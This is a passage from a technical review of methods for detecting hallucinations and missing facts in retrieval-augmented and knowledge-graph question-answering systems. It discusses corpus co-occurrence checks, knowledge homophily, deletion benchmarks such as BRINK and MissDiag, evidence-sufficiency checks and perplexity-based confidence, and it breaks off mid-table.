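Because the training data for Qwen, Llama and the GPT models is undisclosed, Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's corpus as a proxy. They attribute the gains to the large overlap between web corpora. Kandpal and colleagues had found some evidence of such overlap. When they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

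But two corpora can agree on which facts are common and still disagree on which pairs never occur, and the pair check depends on those absent pairs. A simpler explanation for the proxy results is that a corpus of 4 trillion tokens can be used to check facts even for a model that never trained on it. If two names never occur together in the corpus, a claim that connects them is suspect whichever model produced it. The proxy tests therefore show that the counts are useful for other models, but not that the counts measure what those models know.

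### What the pair check misses

To find out which errors the pair check misses, Min and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences in 200 wrong answers from each benchmark.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged by the pair check | 95 (51.9%) | 95 (47.0%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Missed, with a wrong relation | 60 | 63 |
| Flagged after adding a relation check | 149 (81.4%) | 156 (77.2%) |

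Most of the missed sentences link two entities that do occur together but state the wrong relation between them. "Marie Curie discovered Warsaw" is an error of this kind.

The optional relation check applies when the head and tail do occur together. It checks whether the head, relation and tail appear in the corpus as one exact phrase, and triggers a search if they never do. It improved exact match by 2.4 points on HotpotQA and 2.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but increased the number of searches by 39% and 51% respectively, so Min and colleagues leave it off by default. Unlike role support, which counts each entity with the relation, it looks for the whole claim.

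The analysis gives no false-alarm rate, because it counts only hallucinated sentences. Suppose a system writes 1,000 sentences, of which 200 are wrong, and a detector flags half of the wrong ones. If it also flags 5% of the 800 correct sentences, it raises 40 false alarms, and 71% of its flags are right. If it flags half of the correct sentences, it raises 400 false alarms and does no better than flagging sentences at random. A detection rate of about 50% is consistent with either case. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require running the same check on correct sentences.

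The relation check could have a high false-alarm rate, because many true statements never appear in the exact wording it searches for. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for word sequences from ordinary questions. On one benchmark, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions never occurred in the corpus. A phrase containing two names and a relation will usually be longer than five tokens.

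Zhang and colleagues also tested how well counts separate right answers from wrong ones, using two RedPajama models and their training corpus. On questions without a supporting passage, the frequency of a question's wording had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better signal in every test.

Combining the two raised a simple decision tree's accuracy at spotting wrong answers from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but those results varied widely between runs, and a single threshold on the model's probability reached 64.2%. Some of the NQ-Open gain came from catching an easy kind of failure, in which the model printed the marker that introduces a question instead of an answer. The study counted sequences of words, not pairs of entities, so QuCo-RAG's pair check could do better. The results still show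 that a link between frequency and accuracy doesn't guarantee a good detector.

### Names, new facts and storage

QuCo-RAG matches names exactly, so it may find no support for a true claim if the corpus uses "New York City" where the model wrote "NYC". It can also find support for a false claim, because two people with the same name share their counts.

Kandpal and colleagues reduced the problem of mismatched names by linking different names for an entity to one identifier. Linking 2.1 TB of text took about three weeks on 128 processor cores, and the software still made mistakes. When the right answer to a question shared no documents with the question's entity, they discarded the question as a probable linking error. QuCo-RAG instead treats a count of zero shared documents as a sign of hallucination. That is more reasonable for a generated answer, which may be wrong, but mismatched names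 will also cause some of its zero counts.

Min and colleagues accept such false alarms because an unnecessary search does less harm than an undetected error. But Mallen and colleagues' results show that a poor search result can replace a right answer with a wrong one, which weakens the case for accepting false alarms. They would do even more harm in a system that abstained instead of searching.

Counts also go out of date. A corpus indexed in 2024 contains no sports results from 2025, so the pair check could flag both true and false claims about them. Adding newer text would fix this and improve fact-checking, but the counts would become a less reliable sign of what an older model learned, because they would include facts absent from its training data.

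The index for OLMo-2's corpus takes up about 28 TB of disk space and takes about 100 hours to build on 128 processors. A compressed version needs only about 4 TB. Looking up a count takes milliseconds and needs no graphics processor. Min and colleagues used a public server instead of storing the index themselves.

### Estimating knowledge from graph neighbours

*Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a model knows without access to its training text. Homophily is the tendency of connected things to be alike. Here, it means that a model that knows a lot about one entity tends to know a lot about its neighbours in a knowledge graph.

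The method turns each triple into a statement and asks the model whether it is true. The triple's score K is 1 if the model answers "True" and 0 if it answers "False". An entity's score is the average over all the triples T(v) that contain it:

K(v) = (1/|T(v)|) Σ K(triple)

The homophily of an entity is 1 minus the average difference between its score and those of its neighbours N(v):

H(v) = 1 − (1/|N(v)|) Σ_u |K(v) − K(u)|

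Suppose a model accepts every triple in the original toy graph except the one about Marie Curie's Franklin Medal. Curie's score is then 5/6. The Franklin Medal scores 0 and her other five neighbours score 1, so the average difference from hers is (5 × 1/6 + 5/6) / 6 = 0.28 and her homophily is 0.72.

Sahu and colleagues tested five language models on five graphs. Average homophily was mostly above 0.74, the figure for a citation network often used as an example of high homophily. Real neighbours were also more alike than randomly chosen entities.

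Some of this similarity comes from the formula. Two neighbours share at least one triple, and that triple's score counts towards the scores of both entities. Suppose every entity has two triples and the model answers at random. Neighbours then have one answer in common, so their scores differ by 0.5 half the time and by 0 otherwise. The average difference is 0.25, which gives a homophily of 0.75. For two entities that share no triple, the average difference is 0.375 and the homophily is 0.63. In this example, random answers are enough to make neighbours more alike than entities that share no triple, and to put their homophily above the 0.74 benchmark.

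The overlap has less effect on entities with many triples. But in an earlier paper, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team found that entity scores cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that many entities have only one or two triples. Dropping the shared triple from both scores would make the comparison fairer.

### How well neighbours predict a score

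The earlier paper also tested whether neighbours help predict an entity's score. The researchers trained models on entities with known scores, then used them to predict the rest. Some were graph neural networks, which combine each entity's features with those of its neighbours, and others used only the entity's own features. The features were either an arbitrary identifier or a numerical representation of the entity's text. The table gives the average error, so lower is better.

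| Graph | Identifier alone | Identifier and neighbours | Text alone | Text and neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| WD50K | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| PharmKG8K | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MVPKG | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| CoDEx-S | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An arbitrary identifier contains no information about an entity outside the training set, so a model given only the identifier can do little better than guess a typical score. Its errors of 0.16 to 0.28 are therefore the baseline. Adding neighbours lowered these errors by 0.02 to 0.04, and lowered the errors of a model that already had the text by only 0.01 to 0.03. Shared triples may account for part of this improvement too, because a known neighbour's score and the score being predicted both include the answer to the same triple.

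Sahu and colleagues also found that entities with more triples in the graph usually had higher scores, probably because training text mentions them more often. Like the internal probes, the entity score thus measures how familiar an entity is to the model. It averages over all relations, so it can't show which of an entity's facts the model lacks.

The predictions were still useful for choosing which facts to teach a model. In the later paper, Sahu and colleagues selected 4,000 triples per graph for further training, favouring those whose entities had low predicted scores. On average, the model had failed to recognise 61.2% of the triples chosen using neighbours, compared with 57.4% of those chosen by prediction without neighbours and 54.4% of those chosen at random. After training, the models accepted 67.7% of a separate set of triples when the training triples had been chosen using neighbours,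 65.6% when they had been chosen without neighbours, and 60.5% when they had been chosen at random.

In another test, the predicted scores guided a search through the graph towards less familiar entities. This improved accuracy by 0.8 to 3.3 points on two-step questions and by 0.3 to 1.1 points on three-step questions. Such a search can only follow existing links, whereas other systems use graph statistics to restore broken paths.

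### Models that answer yes too often

True-or-false scoring makes all these results less reliable because the scored statements come from the graphs, so a model that answered "True" to everything would get a perfect score. Further training on facts from the same graphs could raise the score just by making the model answer "True" more often.

Shang, Ke and colleagues (2024) found in *OntoFact* that language models lean towards answering "Yes", and added false statements as controls. To test whether a model knows that LeBron James was born in Akron, they first ask whether he was born in "N/A", then in Honolulu, and finally in Akron. The fact counts as known only if the answers are no, no and yes. One model, OPT-13B, answered yes to most questions, including one that placed Allegheny Forest in "N/A".

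OntoFact groups facts by the types of their entities and the relation between them, as in (Person, birthPlace, City). A group counts as unknown if the model fails on more than half of its facts. By this measure, 51.6% of the groups in DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, were unknown to ChatGPT, as were 64.7% of those in YAGO. If one group was unknown, groups with similar types and relations tended to be unknown too.

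Shang and colleagues trained a search program on a third of the groups and had it predict which of the others were unknown. For ChatGPT, it classified 73.2% of the DBpedia groups and 95.2% of the YAGO groups correctly. Labelling every group unknown would have been correct for about 52% and 65% of them, respectively. ChatGPT refused to answer many of the YAGO questions about historical figures, so the YAGO result may partly reflect the program learning to predict refusals.

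Unlike an entity score, these groups depend on the relation. ChatGPT failed on 72% of the tested facts about which plants are hybrids of which species, but that figure doesn't measure its knowledge of plants in other relations. A group is still much broader than role support, which concerns one entity in one relation. The group's failure rate could be used to flag questions about plant hybrids as risky, but the estimated risk would be the same for every plant.

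## How grounded systems identify missing facts

Corpus counts and graph neighbours help estimate what a language model has learned. When the evidence given to a grounded language model contains no answer, the reason also matters, because a gap in the source and a failed search need different responses.

### One question, step by step

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph*, present a system called AnchorRAG. One of their example questions asks which country bordering France contains an airport that serves Nijmegen, a Dutch city. The answer is Germany, where Weeze Airport lies close to the Dutch border. The system works in four stages:

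1. In entity linking, a language model extracts "France" and "Nijmegen" from the question. The system finds graph entities with similar names and prefers those whose relations are close in meaning to the question.
2. In retrieval, the system fetches the relations attached to each chosen entity. A language model keeps the promising ones, such as "nearby_airports" for Nijmegen and "adjoins" for France.
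3. In path search, the system follows those relations to new entities, keeps the relevant triples and repeats. Ideally, one path leads from Nijmegen through Weeze Airport to Germany, and another leads from France to Germany.
4. In answering, a language model reads the triples and either writes an answer or starts another round of search.

Many earlier systems skip the first stage because their benchmarks supply the correct starting entity. In practice, abbreviations and aliases can cause errors at this stage. A system that linked "Nijmegen" to the city's football club would search the wrong part of the graph.

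### Four failures that look alike

| Failure | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The graph lacks the fact | No triple joins Weeze Airport to Nijmegen | Infer the fact or try another source |
| The search misses the fact | The triple exists, but the language model discarded "nearby_airports" | Search again |
| The graph lacks the entity | Nijmegen is not in the graph | Try another source |
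| The question presupposes something false | The question asks for a country bordering Iceland, which has no land borders | Point out the mistake |

In each case, the language model may receive many relevant triples but no path to an answer. Lee's structural signal wouldn't distinguish between these failures either. Iceland would have no table entry for "adjoins", and neither would a country whose borders nobody had recorded. If the search missed a triple that is in the graph, both table entries would exist and the signal would stay at zero.

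*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) shows that no hard rule based only on the observed graph can both reject every unsupported path that is false and keep every one that is true. As with Curie's chemistry prize, the same graph is compatible with the missing fact being true or false, so a rule based only on the graph must be wrong in one of the two cases.

The paper's alternative is to penalise unsupported paths without ruling them out. In the usual form of this penalty, a path's new probability is proportional to p × e^(−λE), where p is the language model's original probability, E is higher when the graph gives less support, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives 60% to an unsupported answer with E = 1 and 40% to a supported answer with E = 0. With λ = 1, the probabilities become about 36% and 64%. As λ grows, the unsupported answer's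 probability approaches zero, as it would be under the hard rule.

### Testing with deleted triples

Researchers rarely know which facts a real graph lacks, so they delete known ones and test whether systems can still answer. The usual protocol comes from Generate-on-Graph (GoG), a 2024 system. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) describes it as deleting a share of the crucial triples, which lie on the path from the question's entity to the answer. For each deleted triple, the protocol also deletes every other relation between the same two entities.

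The 20% and 40% settings therefore refer to shares of the crucial triples, not of the whole graph. If each deletion is independent, a two-step path has a 0.8² = 64% chance of surviving in the first setting and a 0.6² = 36% chance in the second. When a path breaks, another route to the answer may or may not remain. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that a lower score after random deletion could therefore reflect unanswerable questions instead of weak reasoning.

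El Khatib and Difallah note that real graphs have uneven gaps across entity types and tend to lack facts about obscure entities. Random deletion also removes facts about famous entities, which the language model may know from memory. GPT-3.5 answered 76.0% of the questions in WebQSP, one of the main benchmarks, without any graph. Deletion also guarantees that every question has a recorded answer, so a system gains nothing by recognising a false presupposition.

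Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, instead built a dataset of questions from real updates missing from a fixed graph. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, found that GoG answered 13.5% of 200 of these questions correctly, compared with 39% to 66% on the deletion benchmarks. The updated questions can require facts from 2025, which the language model may never have seen, so the difference doesn't come only from how the gaps in the graph arose.

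### BRINK and gaps that a system could infer

Zhou and colleagues designed a benchmark called BRINK to avoid unanswerable questions. They used the program AMIE3 to find rules in a graph, then deleted triples that the rules could restore from the remaining ones. In one example, *Annie Hall* is a film from the United States, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is in US dollars. Together with one of the rules, these triples imply that the film's budget was also in dollars.

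BRINK has 42,265 questions about three graphs: an artificial set of family trees, FB15k-237, and Wikidata5m, which is a large extract from Wikidata. In the main tests, random numbers replaced the entities' names so that language models couldn't answer from memory.

The rules do not guarantee their conclusions. AMIE3 could keep a rule even if the graph contained only 30% of the rule's predictions. One of the paper's examples infers that a child's father and uncle are brothers, but the uncle could be the mother's brother. Still, when Zhou and colleagues supplied the right path and rule, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 90–94% of the questions.

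AMIE3 also has to decide when a missing triple counts against a rule. It can use the partial completeness assumption, which says that if the graph records one of a person's brothers, it records them all. If it records none, a missing brother doesn't count against the rule. Suppose a rule predicts ten brother triples. Four are in the graph, two are missing for people with a recorded brother, and four are missing for people without one. The rule's ordinary confidence is 4/10, or 40%. The partial completeness assumption excludes the last four predictions, so the confidence becomes 4/6, or 67%.

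This assumption depends on head role support, which is whether a person has ever appeared as the head of the relation. It works better for birthplaces than for awards. For example, the toy graph records two of Curie's awards but not her chemistry prize, so the assumption would treat the claim that she won it as false.

Zhou and colleagues measured whether systems recover deleted facts. Among the questions for which a system gave at least one right answer, they counted how often its answers included the one whose triple they had deleted. For GoG, this share fell from 96% to 28% on the family graph and from 57% to 23% on FB15k-237. GoG fills gaps from the language model's memory, which helps little when every entity is a number, so the test is stricter than ordinary use.

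The benchmark's six main systems also recovered the target answers less often after the deletions. On a more lenient measure, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 63.0% for RoG, which trains on the benchmark's questions, and from 57.6% to 45.3% for PoG, which does not. *GR-Agent* presents a later system that gives a language model tools for exploring alternative paths. This system did better than other systems without training and about as well as trained ones.

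On average, about 70% of failures occurred because the system retrieved no path that supported the answer. In the other 30%, it retrieved such a path but still answered wrongly. For example, when asked to name the actor Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage". That triple states the answer directly, so at least one BRINK question requires no inference.

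### MissDiag and the position of the gap

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, tested whether the position of a gap matters. They took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of evidence, removed about 30% of the triples in four different ways, and compared each system's answers before and after the removal. The score is F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it gives. The table shows how many points out of 100 the 13 systems lost.

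| Type of removal | Triples removed first | Median loss | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 6.8 | 1.9 to 12.1 |
| Source-context | Those touching the question's entities but not the answer | 1.2 | −24.1 to 4.2 |
| Relation-level | Those with the most common relation | 5.5 | −5.2 to 11.2 |
| Answer-adjacent | Those touching the answer or one step away | 12.7 | 10.3 to 21.3 |

Removing triples near the answer hurt every system most. Removing context around the question's entities often made little difference and sometimes helped. NSM, a model trained to answer questions from graphs, improved from 46.7 to 70.8, probably because it had less irrelevant evidence to process. A system can therefore look robust to missing facts because the removed triples had been lowering its performance.

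Missing triples did less harm when the graph contained alternative evidence. For four language models that received the triples directly, removing those adjacent to the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points when the evidence graph was small and 7.4 points when it was large. Part of this drop may occur because the prompts list only the remaining triples, so removing those around the answer can also remove its name, and the model can no longer copy it.

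MissDiag and BRINK measure how well systems answer when a fact is missing, not whether they detect that it is missing. Under F1, a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero.

### Filling a gap from memory or from text

When a fact is missing from the graph, a system can let the language model supply it, look for a supporting passage, or infer the link from the rest of the graph. GoG adds the language model's triple and continues as if the graph had contained it. Kang and colleagues compare GoG with their own system, TGComplete, which accepts a triple only if it finds support in Wikipedia.

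When TGComplete reaches a gap, it retrieves five passages and extracts a candidate from them. It rejects the candidate if it conflicts with the graph, such as by giving a person a second birthplace. Otherwise, it calculates

score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × verdict

Agreement runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of articles that mention both entities together. For the verdict, a language model judges whether the passages state the fact and gives 1 for yes, 0.6 for uncertain and 0 for no. TGComplete accepts candidates that score at least 0.5. A candidate with a "yes" therefore always passes, one with a "no" always fails, and one with an "uncertain" passes only if its agreement is at least 0.31. If the candidate fails, the system searches up to two more times and leaves the gap unfilled if those searches also fail.

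Kang and colleagues used 300 questions from WebQSP and 300 from CWQ, a benchmark with more complex questions. The table gives the results with 40% of the crucial triples deleted. A triple counts as correct if it exactly matches a deleted one.

| Benchmark | System | Triples added | Correct triples | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | GoG | 507 | 2.6% | 39.3% |
| CWQ | TGComplete | 158 | 15.2% | 38.3% |
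| WebQSP | GoG | 370 | 13.5% | 64.0% |
| WebQSP | TGComplete | 257 | 21.4% | 68.3% |

TGComplete added fewer triples, and a higher share of them were correct, but neither difference in answer accuracy was statistically significant. In both systems, most of the added triples did not match any of the deleted ones, although some could still be true.

The figures are hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' description of this as a gain in precision with a loss of recall. On CWQ, 15.2% of TGComplete's 158 triples is 24 correct triples, and 2.6% of the 507 it is compared with is 13, yet they report lower recall for TGComplete (6.5% compared with 8.8%). They also count 24.4% of the triples that TGComplete rejected as correct, a higher share than among those it accepted. They may have used a looser standard for the rejected triples, since the paper elsewhere counts matches with triples still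 in the graph.

### Correct triples without a source

Kang and colleagues knew which triples they had deleted, so they could check whether correct triples also had textual support. They searched all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in their collection for any that mentioned both entities in a triple, then had a separate language model judge whether each one stated the fact. Across the deletion settings, 76–96% of the correct triples had no supporting article.

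One reason is that Freebase stores many facts in forms that prose rarely uses, such as identifiers or artificial nodes that join the parts of a complex fact. A fact can also be spread over several sentences or documents, and the test didn't combine evidence from different articles. A wider search of the web might find more support.

A restored triple can therefore be correct without being verifiable. In a narrower search of GoG's triples on CWQ, a nearby passage supported only 4% of the correct triples and 4% of the incorrect ones. Using textual support to detect correct triples there would give an AUROC of about 0.5. TGComplete's higher precision may therefore come mainly from taking its candidates from passages. Textual support still lets a person trace where a fact came from.

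The added triples also had little effect on the answers. At least 95% of GoG's correct answers in the 40% settings did not depend on an unsupported triple it had added. On CWQ, the remaining graph still led to the answer in 66% of these cases, and in another 31% the language model gave the answer without any path to it. When Kang and colleagues applied TGComplete's filter to GoG's triples, the filter rejected 453 of the 507, but accuracy fell only from 39.3% to 38.7%.

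### XoG and inference from graph structure

El Khatib and Difallah's system, XoG, fills gaps using relation statistics and a knowledge-graph embedding. It is the most direct combination of the graph methods with a language model, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
2. For the current entity, XoG lists the relations it has in the graph and adds those common among entities of the same type. The language model reviews this list in groups of about 30 and keeps the relevant relations.
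3. For each relation, the ComplEx embedding scores possible entities for the empty slot and returns the best K. A small language model can filter them by similarity to the question, and the main language model chooses among the rest.
4. The main language model decides whether the resulting paths answer the question. If they don't, XoG repeats the search from the new entities.

The statistic in step 2 is

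ψ(r | e) = F(t, r) / Σ_k F(t, k)

where t is the type of entity e and F(t, r) counts how often entities of that type appear with relation r. If people appear with relations 10,000 times in a graph and 900 of those are birthplaces, the score for birthplace is 0.09. XoG can then suggest looking for Marguerite Perey's birthplace even if the graph has none. The idea draws on Recoin, a 2018 paper about relative completeness in Wikidata.

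A missing entry for Perey and birthplace in Lee's table raises the uncertainty score. XoG's statistic instead marks the missing birthplace as a gap worth filling, because other people have birthplaces. Comparing an entity with others of its type could help separate likely gaps from relations that don't apply, but El Khatib and Difallah didn't test the statistic as a detector.

Type statistics helped XoG find the right relation. On WebQSP, when the language model chose only from the entity's existing relations, it kept the correct first relation for 80% of questions with the complete graph, 35% with 40% of crucial triples deleted, and 11% with 80% deleted. With the type statistics, the figures were 78%, 78% and 77%.

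The embedding affected final answers more than the type statistics did. With 40% of the graph deleted and GPT-3.5 as the language model, XoG answered 77.6% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 73.8% without the type statistics and 62.0% without the embedding. But removing the embedding also lowered accuracy on the complete graph, from 83.7% to 76.2%, so part of its benefit comes from choosing among known facts.

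The next table compares XoG with language models that had no graph and with ToG, which follows only existing triples. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Language model | No graph | ToG, 40% deleted | XoG, 40% deleted | XoG, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| WebQSP | GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
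| WebQSP | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| CWQ | GPT-3.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| CWQ | GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 80.5 |
| CWQ | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 77.6 |

XoG does better than ToG throughout, but some of its gains over using no graph are small. With GPT-3.5 at 40% deletion, the gain is only 1.6 points on each benchmark, although El Khatib and Difallah describe the scores without a graph as well below XoG's. At 80% deletion, XoG's accuracy was 72.3% on WebQSP and 48.7% on CWQ, lower than GPT-3.5's without a graph, so grounding a model in a very incomplete graph can make it less accurate.

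XoG also did well on BRINK's Wikidata questions, this time with real entity names. Its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.52 after the deletions, while the other systems not trained on such questions fell to between 0.32 and 0.40. The best system trained on such questions still scored 0.68.

Most of XoG's remaining errors come from the search. With 40% of triples deleted, the retrieved paths lacked the right answer in about 90% of its errors on WebQSP. The embedding also ranked the correct entity lower as more triples were deleted, with its average rank falling from 2 on the complete graph to 15 at 40% deletion and 51 at 80%.

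XoG proposes missing facts, but it doesn't measure how uncertain they are. The embedding returns its K best candidates even if none is true, so it would suggest neighbours for Iceland, which has no land borders. The language model might reject them all, but XoG has no calibrated threshold for doing so. El Khatib and Difallah didn't test whether it abstains when it should.

### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

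A different approach is to check the evidence before answering. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the evidence sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

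The check doesn't require the right answer, so a system can use it on new questions, but it doesn't establish that the evidence is true. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), an example question asks which laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage naming CERN counts as sufficient, even though the story about the room is a myth that the question presupposes and the passage repeats.

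Joren and colleagues compared automatic raters with human labels on whether the evidence was sufficient to answer the question, using 115 pairs of questions and evidence. The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. They then used it to classify the evidence in three benchmarks. On MuSiQue, it rated the evidence insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

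Adding retrieved evidence made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval makes more questions answerable. But Rashtchian and Juan report that the smaller model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without evidence and 66.1% with insufficient evidence. If the second figure covers only questions for which the search failed, those questions may also be harder.

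Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose evidence was rated insufficient. Some of these answers came from what the models had learned in training, either alone or combined with partial evidence, and some were correct guesses between two options. In other cases, the rater had wrongly labeled the evidence insufficient.

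Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer, using logistic regression to predict errors. They compared this with confidence alone at the same answer rates. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5% at an answer rate near 70%, and Gemma's by more than 10% at its lowest answer rates. The label made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, where its weight in the regression was zero.

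An "insufficient" label doesn't show whether the source lacks the fact or the search missed it. Joren and colleagues left questions with false premises out of one of their benchmarks, so they didn't test whether the check could recognise them.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that uses the check to decide when to search again. In one example, the question is about a patient's medications, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system identifies this gap and searches specifically for rashes and adverse events.

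This system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly when it had to choose among four document collections, three of which were distractions. Google, which sells the system, reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval. These results suggest that identifying the missing information helps when the search has missed a fact. Google doesn't report how often the system abstains when none of the documents contains the fact.

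## Confidence scores for answers based on retrieved evidence

A sufficiency check describes the evidence, whereas a confidence score describes the answer. For a grounded language model, the right score depends on what the source contains, what the search found and what the model remembers. Suppose a search finds the necessary fact for 70% of questions. If the model answers 95% of those correctly, and 40% of the others from memory, its overall accuracy is

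0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

A system might find the evidence it needs for 70% of questions, then answer 95% of those correctly and 40% of the rest. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.785 would be perfectly calibrated, but the score wouldn't show which answers lacked evidence. A score of 0.95 when the search succeeded and 0.4 when it failed would be more useful. Both numbers would change with a different model, and the 70% would change with a different retriever or source, so a score tuned for one system may be wrong for another.

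### Perplexity when evidence is sparse

One of the cheapest scores is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of an answer the probabilities p_1, …, p_n, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.18. If a wrong date lowers the second probability to 0.05, the perplexity rises to 4.71. The probabilities depend on both the model's weights and the retrieved text in the prompt.

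Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested whether perplexity can identify answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. They used four open models with up to 14 billion parameters and two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and SQuAD. To create unsupported answers, they prompted the models to insert a false name, date, number or other detail. They then matched supported and unsupported answers by length, so that length alone barely distinguished them (AUROC 0.50 to 0.53). Perplexity distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

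Inserted claims are an easy test because the evidence in the prompt often states the original detail, which makes a replacement almost certain to be surprising. Random corruptions are similarly easy for an embedding model to reject.

Ansari and Agrahari also let the models answer normally with fewer retrieved passages, and a language model judged whether the passages supported each answer. With only one passage, the ordering reversed in two settings:

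| Model and benchmark | Passages | Unsupported answers | AUROC of perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 of 100 | 0.285 | 0.180 to 0.400 |
| Gemma-3-4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 of 100 | 0.754 | 0.644 to 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 of 100 | 0.200 | 0.069 to 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 of 100 | 0.757 | 0.658 to 0.847 |

An AUROC of 0.200 means that the unsupported answer was more surprising than the supported one in only about a fifth of the pairs. If the passage lacks the decisive fact, the model can use what it learned in training to produce a plausible, unsurprising answer. A supported answer may include an unfamiliar name copied from the passage, which could make it more surprising. Ansari and Agrahari found another cause when they read the responses. Some declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage didn't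 support, so they counted as unsupported even though they weren't confident errors.

The samples are small. Only seven of Qwen's 100 one-passage answers were supported, and the AUROC of 0.200 comes from comparing those seven with the unsupported ones. Moving one of the seven from one end of the ranking to the other would change the AUROC by 1/7, or about 0.14. Ansari and Agrahari tested five one-passage settings but give exact AUROCs only for these two, which they describe as prone to reversal. The one-passage and two-passage answers also come from separate runs with separate labels, so the recovery may not be due entirely to the second passage.

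The reversal resembles what happened to Lee's missing-support score after further training. In both cases, a fixed rule for interpreting the score stopped working when the system changed. The reversal also supports QuCo-RAG's decision to rely on corpus counts instead of the model's own probabilities.

Ansari and Agrahari also used 875 question-answering examples from RAGTruth, a larger collection of responses that people had checked against the evidence. Perplexity had an average AUROC of only 0.584 on these examples. Other models had written the answers, so perplexity measured how surprising their text was rather than how confident they had been. This may partly explain the low score. Combining perplexity and other token probabilities with the distance between numerical representations of the answer and the evidence raised the average to 0.643. On the inserted claims, the same combination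 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035, compared with 0.072 for perplexity after Platt scaling.

### Unsupported answers and false answers

An answer is unsupported if the retrieved evidence doesn't back it, even if the answer is true. Suppose a search returns only Marie Curie's birthplace and citizenship. The answers that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and that she discovered uranium are then both unsupported, though only the first is true. An answer can also be supported but false, as when it repeats a myth found in the retrieved evidence, such as the one about room 404 at CERN.

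Ansari and Agrahari labeled answers only by whether the retrieved evidence supported them. A model could have low perplexity on an unsupported answer because it remembered the right fact, as leading models often did when Joren and colleagues tested them with insufficient evidence. The reversal shows that perplexity is a poor measure of support when retrieval is sparse, but measuring how often the models were confidently wrong would require checking whether the unsupported answers were true.

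The better target for a confidence score depends on its use. A lawyer who must cite a source needs to know whether the evidence supports the answer, while someone settling a quiz question mostly needs to know whether the answer is true. A detector trained to check for support would be right to flag the chemistry prize answer for the lawyer, but the same flag would be a false alarm for the person settling the quiz question.

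### Accuracy and uncertainty across retrieval methods

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of retrieving and using documents in *URAG*, using eight datasets covering medicine, programming, science, mathematics and general text. They turned every task into multiple-choice questions, using a language model to write wrong options meant to be plausible. They then used conformal prediction to produce a set of options for each question, with thresholds intended to include the right option about 90% of the time. A larger set therefore means more uncertainty.

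The table shows averages over the eight datasets for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval and for four of the methods. Three of the methods use the same model, while FiD uses an older and weaker one.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
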